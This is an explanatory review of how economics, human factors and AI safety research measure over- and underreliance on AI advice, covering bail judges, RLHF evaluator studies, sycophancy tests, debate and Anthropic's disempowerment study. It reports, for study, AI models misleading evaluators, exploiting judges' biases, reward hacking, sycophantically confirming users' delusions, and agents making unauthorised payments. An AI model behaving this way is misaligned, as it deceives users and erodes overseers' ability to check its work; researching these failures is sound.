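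Later work supports the finding that people give AI too little weight, but not that double-counting is always a serious problem. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) analysed crowd workers who answered multiple-choice questions alone and then again after consulting a chatbot. The workers gave the chatbot's information roughly a quarter of the weight they should have, but their accuracy still rose from 61% to 82%.

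The workers did not treat the chatbot's evidence as fully independent of their own, and the two overlapped little. Kong and colleagues estimated that the workers already had only 7% of the evidence behind GPT-4o's answers and 13% of the evidence behind those of the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. In their model, a weak AI lowers the accuracy of someone who ignores overlap only when the overlap exceeds 1 − (trust ÷ 2), where trust is 1 for a person who gives the AI its full weight. That threshold is 50% at full trust and about 86% at the workers' estimated trust of 0.285. Giving an AI too little weight can therefore protect people against double-counting evidence, and raising their trust could make them less accurate.

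With GPT-4o, the workers reached 85.1% accuracy, while the model alone reached 88.4%. They followed the model in 70% of disagreements. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and the model's, using the worker's stated confidence and the model's accuracy on each question. The rule followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than the workers. But the same kind of rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers who used Llama. Those workers could read the model's reasoning and sometimes see that it was bad, while the rule could not. More generally, a researcher who uses the Bayesian benchmark but knows less than the participants may record their good judgment as an error.

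Other evidence suggests that the weight people give AI is not fixed. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 people 160 photographs each and asked for the probability that the person pictured was over 21. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here how the AI arrives at its advice.) An AI then labelled each photograph "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answers. The AI was right 76% of the time, and participants' accuracy rose from 62% to 66%.

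When the AI disagreed, people who had been nearly certain that someone was under 21 raised their estimate of the chance that the person was over 21 from an average of 2.5% to 31.8%. People who started just below 50% moved up by only about 8 points. The AI labeled 83% of people over 21 as "over 21", along with 30% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. If participants' own estimates were reliable and independent of the AI's, Bayes' rule would raise an estimate of 2.5% to only about 7%, but one of 45% to 69%. By that calculation, participants gave the AI too much weight when they were confident and too little when they were unsure. An equation with a single weight for the AI can't reproduce this pattern, and the version that Kovach and colleagues tested predicted people's answers less well than two rival models.

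Moving so far may have been sensible, since people who say they are 97.5% sure are often wrong. Kovach and colleagues also point out that there is no unique Bayesian benchmark when people don't know how an AI produces its advice, because what they ought to conclude depends on what they assume about the AI. Half of the participants received the AI's accuracy figures and updated in much the same way as the rest, so not knowing those figures was probably not the main cause of the pattern.

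### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

The best-known finding about people who use algorithms too little came from psychology. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with nearly 2,400 participants. In some studies, people used information from business students' applications to forecast how well the students had done, and in others they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information.

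Four of the studies randomly assigned people to see the model's past forecasts, human forecasts, both or neither, along with the true answers. Everyone then chose whether the model or a human would make the forecasts that determined their bonus. The human was usually the participant, but in one study it was somebody else.

The model was better in every study. In the airline task, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Yet participants who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they saw it beat the human (though in one of the smaller studies this last result could have been chance). Seeing the model make mistakes lowered people's confidence in it in all four studies, while seeing a human make larger mistakes lowered confidence in the human in only one. In the first study, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 using the model's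 forecasts and $1.38, or 40 cents less, using their own.

The idea of algorithm aversion spread quickly to business research. Dietvorst and his two colleagues all worked at the Wharton School, a business school, and the University of Pennsylvania's archive lists their article under finance, although it appeared in a psychology journal. A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, presents the aversion as a major challenge for organisations that want accurate forecasts. Economists adopted the idea too, and Agarwal and colleagues say their result echoes the 2015 finding.

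Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, complain that other researchers cite the 2015 article as proof that people distrust algorithms in general. The article's claim was about how people respond after seeing an algorithm err. Its participants who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the human.

Logg and colleagues found that people can prefer advice from algorithms to advice from other people. They gave participants identical advice and changed only the label. When people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, they moved 45% of the way towards the advice if it was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 30% if it was labelled as coming from other people. The gap was similar for predictions about pop songs (37% and 21%) and romantic attraction (38% and 26%). The researchers also asked 119 academics to predict the attraction result, and on average the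 academics expected people to favour human advice.

People's preference for algorithms weakened when they chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals with forecasting experience also relied on algorithms less than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

These results conflict less than their names suggest, because the researchers compared different things. Dietvorst and colleagues compared an algorithm that people had seen err with a human forecaster, while Logg and colleagues compared advice under two labels. Neither comparison shows whether people gave the algorithm the correct weight. In the photograph experiment, the advice was the average guess of 415 people and was only one pound off, so participants should have moved well over halfway towards it. They gave it more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm than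 from other people, but still too little. Their behaviour therefore counts as algorithm appreciation when the two labels are compared, and as automation neglect when it is measured against the correct weight.

### Missing outcomes in bail decisions

In these experiments, the researchers had a correct answer to compare with every decision. Outside the laboratory, the decision itself often determines whether anyone learns the correct answer. Economists call this the selective labels problem, and bail is their standard example. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, often with an algorithm's recommendation. Researchers can later see whether a released defendant missed court or was arrested again, but they can't see what a detained defendant would have done if released.

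Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 1,000 defendants, and a judge releases 800 and detains 200. Of the 800 released, 80 (10%) miss their court dates. If 10% of the 200 would also have missed court, the judge detained people who were no riskier than those released, and jailed 180 who would have turned up. If half of the 200 would have missed court, the judge spotted a risk that the algorithm had not detected. The court's records would be the same in both cases because the 200 were never released.

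Economists often estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. They can do this because courts assign many cases to judges more or less at random, and lenient judges release some of the kinds of defendants that strict judges detain. The outcomes of those releases help show how well a judge's overrides work on average, but not what any one detained defendant would have done.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used similar methods to study judges in a US city. When overriding the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Forbidding overrides would therefore have prevented some good decisions as well as bad ones.

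This fits *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, an earlier study of bail in which Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) concluded that judges respond to noise as if it were useful information. They also warned that comparing judges with algorithms requires stating explicitly what each decision is worth. A judge who considers more than the risk of misconduct may look inaccurate when they are pursuing a different goal.

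Recommendations can also change the consequences of a decision for the judge. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces the negative consequences of certain decisions for judges. For example, a judge might follow a recommendation to release someone, even without believing it is right, because they expect less blame if that person later commits a crime.

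Elections appear to have a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang report that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. A count of overrides would show these judges relying more on the algorithm before an election, though their opinion of it may not have changed.

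### When costs are unknown or nobody can score the outcome

To put a cost on a failure, economists need to know how bad each kind of error is, and for whom. Agarwal and colleagues did not know the dollar cost of a missed diagnosis, so they solved the delegation problem for a wide range of values. Sometimes that is enough. For example, a missed lung condition probably costs more than $100, which rules out leaving almost everything to the AI. But they inferred how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm from the radiologists' own decisions, and patients might disagree with those priorities. If radiologists order too much follow-up because they fear lawsuits, the method will treat that fear as part of the correct goal.

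Scoring the outcome is a bigger obstacle, because without a correct answer researchers can't estimate a likelihood ratio or say how much weight the advice deserved. Kong and colleagues avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions and analysing only the cases where the chatbot recommended a definite option. Most conversations with a chatbot would lack either a correct answer or a definite recommendation.

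The method also requires a record of the judgments people make without the AI, which few workplaces keep. Because the calculation covers one decision at a time, it leaves out effects on later decisions, such as those from a loss of skill. Economists could include that loss in the calculation, but someone would first have to estimate it.

The scores can be wrong even when a panel supplies the answers. If a model detects a tumour that all five specialists miss, the analysis will count the model's prediction as a mistake, and will count a radiologist who believed it as having given the AI too much weight.

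## How AI safety research measures reliance failures

AI safety researchers usually measure how often people approve AI work that is wrong. Human factors researchers measure much the same thing, but they look for causes in the person, the interface or the workload, while safety researchers tend to look at how developers trained the model. The person checking an AI's work is often also helping to train it, so the model may learn to repeat mistakes that the person misses.

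### Supervising work that people cannot fully check

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) made scalable oversight one of five problems in a technical agenda, according to Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). Another was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

At first, supervising AI was difficult largely because of the time and effort it took. A person can tell whether a robot has cleaned a room properly, but can't inspect the room after every movement. As models improved, supervision also became difficult because people were less able to judge the models' work. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, describe scalable oversight as both reducing the time and effort that supervision takes and helping the supervisors.

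Human judgments matter so much in AI safety research because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. People rate or compare a model's answers. Developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then train the first to give answers that the second scores highly. If the raters can't tell a true answer from a convincing false one, the training doesn't favor the true answer.

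In 2019, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that training AI on human judgments will work only if researchers know when those judgments are reliable. They proposed studying this with experiments on people, some of which would not need an AI because a person could play its part.

Safety researchers nonetheless tend to describe the resulting failures as faults in the AI or its training. Roytburg and Miller observe that the field often attributes failure to a mis-specified objective, meaning that developers rewarded the wrong thing. Shen and colleagues, who reviewed more than 400 papers on alignment (making AI systems do what people want), criticize much of this research for aiming only to fit AI to people and neglecting how people change as they use it. Researchers call it "judge hacking" when an AI learns to exploit the biases of whoever evaluates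 it. Although the evaluator's bias is part of that explanation, researchers usually set out to fix the training.

### Sycophancy tests

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when that is wrong. In a typical test, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint about what the user believes, and record how often the hint changes the answer. In another, they dispute a correct answer to see whether the model abandons it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note that human feedback can encourage sycophancy by rewarding agreement or flattery over accuracy.

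Sycophancy tests need no human participants, so they can record a failure even if every real user would have ignored the answer. They also detect a failure that Schemmer and colleagues' two measures leave out, in which the AI agrees with someone who is already wrong. For example, if someone wrongly believes that two medicines are safe to take together and a chatbot agrees, the test records a failure.

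There is some evidence that sycophancy in models changes what people do. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, who found that people were less willing to repair a conflict with someone after interacting with a sycophantic model. Research reviewed in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also found that people prefer sycophantic models to less sycophantic ones and trust them more.

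### Sandwiching

Sandwiching experiments test whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do about a task. Non-experts supervise the model, and experts then score the result, because judging it requires someone who knows more than the model. The name refers to the model's ability falling between that of the two groups. If a method of supervision brings the non-experts' answers close to the experts', it might also help future experts supervise a model that is better than they are.

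Bowman and colleagues published an early experiment of this kind in 2022. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), they used question-answering tasks to study whether a model's help could bring non-experts closer to expert judgment.

The design depends on experts who are still better than the model, and there are fewer tasks with such experts each year. Researchers can also create the gap artificially by giving the supervisors little time or hiding information from them. But someone who hasn't read a document might need only a quotation from it, which might not help someone who has read the document and can't understand it.

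### Evaluators misled by trained models

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reports the best-known experiment on misled evaluators. The experiment tested whether ordinary training on human approval makes a model better at its task or only better at looking right. People evaluated work that two small models produced before and after the training. One model answered questions about long passages, and the other wrote programs.

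For the reading task, 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. They could see the passage and the model's argument for its choice. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. They didn't know which version of the model they were evaluating, and nobody saw the same question twice. The correct answers came from people who worked without a time limit.

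| Task and source of the training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after training | Wrong outputs approved, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading; human judgments of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading; general preferences between chatbots | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming; passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training increased the evaluators' overall approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. The last column is effectively an overreliance rate, though Wen and colleagues don't call it that. They calculated it only for questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

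The evaluators kept up their effort when checking the trained model's output. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). But the trained model's fabricated evidence was more convincing, and its faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests that evaluators wrote. The model was what had changed, so it made sense for Wen and colleagues to blame the training. A human factors researcher looking at the same data might have asked whether three minutes was enough.

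Wen and colleagues mainly measured correctness, approval, overall error and the approval of wrong outputs. None of these measures isolates how often evaluators rejected correct work, so underreliance is an unknown part of the overall error rate.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged the claim about training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they found major bugs in the experiment's code. For example, the code truncated about 35% of the programming problems given to the model during training. A model that can't see the whole problem has little chance of learning to solve it, but it can still learn to write answers that look right. They fixed the bugs in one of the three setups, the reading task with general preferences, and found no evidence that training taught the model to mislead. Training appeared to make the model more accurate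 instead. In a version posted on the forum LessWrong, they add that they don't dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

The bugs don't affect the finding that evaluators were easy to fool. The 45 evaluators had relevant experience and were paid to be accurate, but they still approved many wrong outputs, and approved more when the outputs were more polished. However, the experiment is now weak evidence that ordinary training produces such outputs, at least until someone repairs and reruns the other two setups.

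### Debate

Irving and two colleagues proposed debate as a remedy in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who may know less than either picks a winner. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than the truth against an equally capable opponent looking for flaws. Researchers usually measure success by the judge's accuracy. They can't easily count overreliance, because each AI system recommends a different answer and the judge has to reject one.

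Early results on debate were mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment in which short debates didn't help judges. Debate worked better than advice from a single AI when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. Without that advantage, debate was not consistently better than having the judge answer alone.

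Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people and hid no information from the judges. The judges chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, then chose again after reading a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among judges who heard from only one AI, which was assigned to argue for either the right or the wrong statement.

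The advantage of debate is less certain than those figures suggest. The debate judges started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of their gain may have been a return to normal. They finished about nine points ahead of the other group, but the percentages imply groups of only about 92 and 80 people, so the gap could be chance. In another experiment, people who read a debate before discussing it improved from 52.0% to 63.0%. That gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but it was in the same direction, so debate probably does help people somewhat.

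Debate doesn't yet make human judges good supervisors. The best method, a vote weighted by each judge's confidence, was right on 65.3% of two-option questions. AI judges were more accurate before debate, but debate did not reliably help them. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance.

Judges can also respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one debate about a detective story, in which one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: extra length, needless jargon, logical fallacies, or an attempt to anchor the judge on early information. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage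 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), so switching a trick from one side to the other changed the verdict by about 17 points.

This is probably more than ordinary persuasive writing would achieve, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. Also, only one side in each debate used a trick. Two AI systems trained to win would presumably both use tricks, and the effects might partly cancel.

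Newer research often uses debate to train models as well as to test judges. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debaters trained with a weaker AI as judge. The training improved accuracy in mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training produced less reward hacking than a standard method based on AI feedback.

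Some researchers have abandoned contests. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that AI systems work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify. This raised judges' accuracy by an average of 12.9%. But all such methods may become less effective as the gap in ability between the overseer and the supervised system grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2025 study of four oversight games. Debate worked best for a given gap, but every method's success rate fell as the supervised system became stronger.

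### Disempowerment in real conversations

These experiments can't show how often AI misleads people in everyday life. Sharma and colleagues, a group led by Anthropic researchers, looked for evidence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025.

The researchers defined people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. They could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values or does next, so they mainly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. After a smaller model filtered out irrelevant conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 rated each type of disempowerment potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The rates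 below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Type of potential | What counts as severe | Frequency of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms delusional beliefs or provides fabricated information | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically hands moral judgments to the AI | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different parts of life | About 1 in 6,000 |

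Mild cases of each type were much more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

In severe cases of reality distortion, Claude told users that their theories about conspiracies against them were "CONFIRMED". In cases of action distortion, it often wrote complete messages for users to send to partners or relatives. Some users sent the messages and returned to say they regretted it. The researchers found signs that users had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since most people who regret sending a message don't return to say so.

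The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values or adopted someone else's value judgment. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

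This would be worrying if developers trained models directly on such ratings. To see what training might reward in practice, Sharma and colleagues had one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers choose the best of up to 32 responses to each of 360 test prompts. Choosing from more responses did not change the share of disempowering ones much, so the scoring model neither reproduced users' apparent preference for them nor did much to reduce them.

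The rates are rough, and the researchers warn against treating them as precise. More than 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, where "mild" is within one level of everything except "severe". Rare events are also easy to overcount. If the classifier wrongly labelled one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the reported rate for reality distortion. Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the cause was the models, the users or a change in who gave ratings.

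The definitions also determine which failures can be counted. Underreliance has no category of its own. If a user rejects an accurate correction and keeps a false belief, the rating for reality distortion would probably be "none", because that rating describes an AI that provides accurate information and corrects misunderstandings. Losing a skill doesn't count either, unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS.

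The study is less inclined than most safety research to blame the model alone. Sycophantic agreement was the most common way Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, but Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy would not be enough. Users often asked Claude what to do and accepted the answer with little resistance.

### Rare, severe and systematic errors

Safety researchers care about errors that barely affect average accuracy, partly because so many people use AI. Sharma and colleagues calculate from the rate they found that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. A single error can also do serious harm. Mitchell and colleagues point out that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, can delete files or make unauthorised payments. An agent that did this once in ten thousand tasks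 could still have high average accuracy.

Human factors researchers share this concern, having studied rare faults in reliable machines for decades. But when a model is trained on human approval, a systematic error by the evaluators can make a rare fault common. Suppose evaluators approve 10% of bad answers at random. Good answers are still approved more often, so the model learns roughly what it should. Now suppose they approve only 1% of bad answers, but always the ones that cite an invented study. The evaluators are more accurate in this second case, yet a model trained on their approval can improve its score by inventing more studies.

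Average accuracy can completely hide this kind of weakness. In Liu and colleagues' debates, the tricks favoured the culprit's accuser in half the manipulated dialogues and the innocent suspect's accuser in the other half, so their effects on accuracy could have cancelled out. A model rewarded for winning would have no reason to use the tricks so evenly, and could use them whenever it was wrong.

### Older research on human judgment

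*The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, argues that AI developers have made little use of psychologists' decades of research on biased judgment when collecting human feedback. It points out that adding an irrelevant third option can change which of two others people prefer. If this happens when raters compare a chatbot's answers, which answer earns the reward may depend on which other answers the raters saw. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Irving and others, argues that such properties of human judgment remain "strikingly under-examined", much the same complaint that Irving and Askell made in 2019.

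Older automation experiments generally used a machine whose errors did not adapt to the person checking it. In Skitka's flying task, the researchers chose beforehand the twelve events on which the aid would fail, so it would have failed on the same twelve whatever the students checked. If training had taught those students to check the gauges more often, they would have caught more errors, and the improvement might have lasted.

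A model that learns from its reviewers' approval could make different errors as reviewers get better at catching the old ones. If reviewers learn to check citations, inventing studies will stop earning approval, and the remaining errors will be ones that reviewers still overlook. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar feedback loop, in which tired reviewers approve plans that read smoothly, developers treat the approvals as a sign of success, and later versions of the system write plans that are even easier to skim. They present this as a risk and have not measured it. The most direct experimental evidence for it was Wen and colleagues' study, which is now in doubt.

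The reply also fits some situations better than others. A hospital that installs a diagnostic model and leaves it unchanged has a tool much like those in the older experiments, so the older findings should mostly hold. A chatbot, by contrast, can adapt to its user within a single conversation, as sycophancy tests show, and its next version may learn from that user's ratings.

A list of known human biases is useful even where errors do adapt, because it suggests what a model might learn to exploit. Liu and colleagues chose their four tricks from research on bias, and the tricks worked in combination. Mitchell and colleagues also borrow from the older field when they recommend planting known errors in an AI's work to see whether reviewers catch them, much as Skitka staged failures for her students. But reviewers could catch every planted error and still miss the ones that a model has learned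 to hide, because people can only plant the kinds of error they have thought of.

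## One set of decisions scored by all three fields

This example and its numbers are invented so that all three fields can score the same decisions. A person answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions. After answering each one, they see an AI's answer and may change their own. The AI is right on 900 questions and wrong on 100.

| AI's answer | Person's first answer | What the person does next | Cases | Final answer |
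|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Keeps it | 740 | Right |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the AI's | 104 | Right |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps it | 56 | Wrong |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps it | 36 | Right |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the AI's | 24 | Wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | Keeps it | 40 | Wrong |

The person alone gets 800 right (740 + 60), or 80%, and the AI alone gets 90%. Together they get 880 right (740 + 104 + 36), or 88%.

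### Three verdicts

A human factors researcher would probably start with the AI's 100 mistakes. The person accepted 64 of them (24 + 40) and rejected only 56 of the 900 correct answers (6%), which looks like overreliance.

The overreliance rate depends on how the 40 cases in which the person and the AI were both wrong from the start are treated. The older approach, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts all 40 as overreliance and gives a rate of 64%. Schemmer and colleagues' measures leave them out and give 40% (24 of 60), which is close to the 35% rate at which the person kept a wrong answer against good advice (56 of 160). Raees and Papangelis's own formula divides the 24 by all 220 initial disagreements and gives 11%.

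An economist would notice that the person made 120 errors, while always following the AI would have produced 100. The AI was right in 160 of the 220 disagreements (73%), but the person sided with it in only 128 (58%). They overruled it in the other 92 and were wrong in 56 of those. This is underreliance, and the Bayesian benchmark could only make the shortfall larger.

An AI safety researcher would treat the person as a check that catches 36 of 100 errors, and would ask whether the 64 missed errors include the dangerous ones. Suppose five of the 100 would do serious harm. If the person is no better at spotting those than the rest, about three of the five will get through. But the table would look the same whether the person caught all five or none.

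Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the first two verdicts also contradict each other in real experiments. People with AI help often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet when researchers trace the errors, they find that these come mainly from people accepting the AI's mistakes, which suggests that they rely on it too much.

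### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection can score the same person without requiring a choice between these verdicts. If a wrong AI answer counts as the signal, the hit rate is 0.36 and the false alarm rate is 0.062 (56 ÷ 900). These give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.18 and a criterion (c) of about 0.95. The person has some ability to spot bad answers but leans heavily towards accepting whatever the AI gives.

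The calculation also works on the person's first answers, if an answer that differs from the AI's counts as rejecting it. The first answers differed from 60 of the AI's 100 wrong answers and 160 of its 900 right ones. The sensitivity is again about 1.18, but the criterion is only about 0.34. Seeing the AI's answers made this person more accepting without making them better at telling good answers from bad. They gave up a larger share of their mistaken objections (65%) than of their sound ones (40%), as would anyone who only demanded stronger evidence before disagreeing.

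Experimental evidence suggests that AI advice can shift people's criterion without changing their sensitivity. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words. The signal here was the theme, not an AI error. Some people worked alone, and others saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before saying that a theme was present. People who knew more about the task were better at it, but their knowledge had no effect on their criterion. A researcher who recorded only accuracy would have missed the shift, though its size is uncertain because each person completed only 20 trials.

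The method also suits AI safety, where the overseer may itself be a model. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies it to AI models that check other AI systems' recommendations.

### What a missed error costs

If a missed AI error is k times as bad as a wrong override, the person's 64 missed errors and 56 wrong overrides are together as bad as 64k + 56 wrong overrides. Always following the AI would miss 100 errors, which is as bad as 100k wrong overrides. The person therefore does better than always following the AI if k is greater than 56/36, or about 1.56.

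The person can beat a simple rule without behaving ideally. When one AI answer in ten is wrong, the best criterion satisfies c × d′ = ln(9 ÷ k). Given this person's sensitivity, their criterion is the best one only if k is about 2.95.

| k | Cost of the person's mistakes | Cost of always following the AI | Lowest possible cost at this sensitivity | The person should have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100 | 96 | Overruled the AI less |
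| 2 | 184 | 200 | 179 | Overruled it less |
| 2.95 | 245 | 295 | 245 | Changed nothing |
| 5 | 376 | 500 | 357 | Overruled it more |

The same behaviour is therefore underreliance if k is below 2.95 and overreliance if it is above. Once k exceeds about 4.3 (104 ÷ 24), the person would do better to ignore the AI and keep their first answers.

Each of the three verdicts implies a value of k. Comparing 120 errors with 100 treats every error as equally bad, which sets k at 1. Economists don't have to weight errors equally, and Agarwal and colleagues tried a wide range of weights for a missed diagnosis. The rate at which people accept or catch AI errors leaves out wrong overrides, which makes sense only if k is very large.

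A realistic k also has to include more than the harm of a missed error. The version of the formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) adds the benefit of catching an error to the harm of missing it, and the benefit of leaving a correct statement alone to the harm of changing it. If someone who catches an error also reports it and the developer fixes the model, k is higher than it would be based on the harm in that one case alone.

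Break-even points differ widely between real studies. The Guangzhou pathologists rejected 344 correct predictions and 27 wrong ones, so they did better than always following the model only if accepting a wrong prediction was more than about 12.7 times as bad as rejecting a correct one. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with people's first answers, they adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and resisted it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. They resisted advice more often than the person in the example, but their break-even point was only about 1.3 because the AI was wrong more often.

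In practice, how bad a mistake is usually depends on its outcome, such as a missed disease or a false alarm, so k depends on which kind of mistake the AI tends to make. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, assigned weights directly to outcomes. They analysed interim data from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw an algorithm's bail recommendation in a random half of 1,891 cases. The recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The judge alone was preferable to the algorithm alone if unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date. When the outcome was new violent crime, the threshold was 0.35, probably because such crime was rare and harsher decisions could prevent little of it.

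A single k can also mislead when some errors are far worse than others. Suppose a wrong override does one unit of harm, each of the five dangerous AI errors in the constructed example does 100, and each of the other 95 does one. The average AI error then does 5.95 units of harm. With k set to that average, the person should easily do better than always following the AI, which does 595 units. But the person's mistakes do 120 units of harm if they catch all five dangerous errors and 615 if they miss all five, which is worse than copying the AI.

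### Relying too much or on the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues propose a framework that separates how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. In the example, it is 58%. They compare this level with that of a rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and picks the answer with the better expected payoff. A person overrelies if their reliance level is higher than the rational one and underrelies if it is lower.

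The framework then compares four scores. The figures below count every right answer equally and assume a rational decision-maker who always knows which answer is right.

| Score | Meaning | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | Always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better | 900 |
| Rational benchmark | Choosing the better answer in every case | 960 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | Choosing as well as possible while following the AI exactly as often as the person did | 928 |
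| Actual performance | What the person achieved | 880 |

The gap between 960 and 928 is *reliance loss*, the answers lost by following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between 928 and 880 is *discrimination loss*, the answers lost by following it in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline to compare experiments. This person relies on the AI less than the rational level of 73%, but 48 of the 80 lost answers come from poor discrimination.

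That split depends heavily on what a rational person could have known. Reaching 960 would require knowing every time the AI was wrong. A person with a sensitivity of 1.18 could expect at most about 904, by following the AI in about 93% of disagreements. By that standard the person lost only 24 answers, all to reliance loss, because signal detection treats the sensitivity a person showed as the most they could have had. The first calculation is a reason to teach this person to recognise bad answers, while the second is a reason to tell them to defer more. Guo, Wu and colleagues recognise the problem and calculate an upper bound based on hindsight and a lower bound that groups similar cases together.

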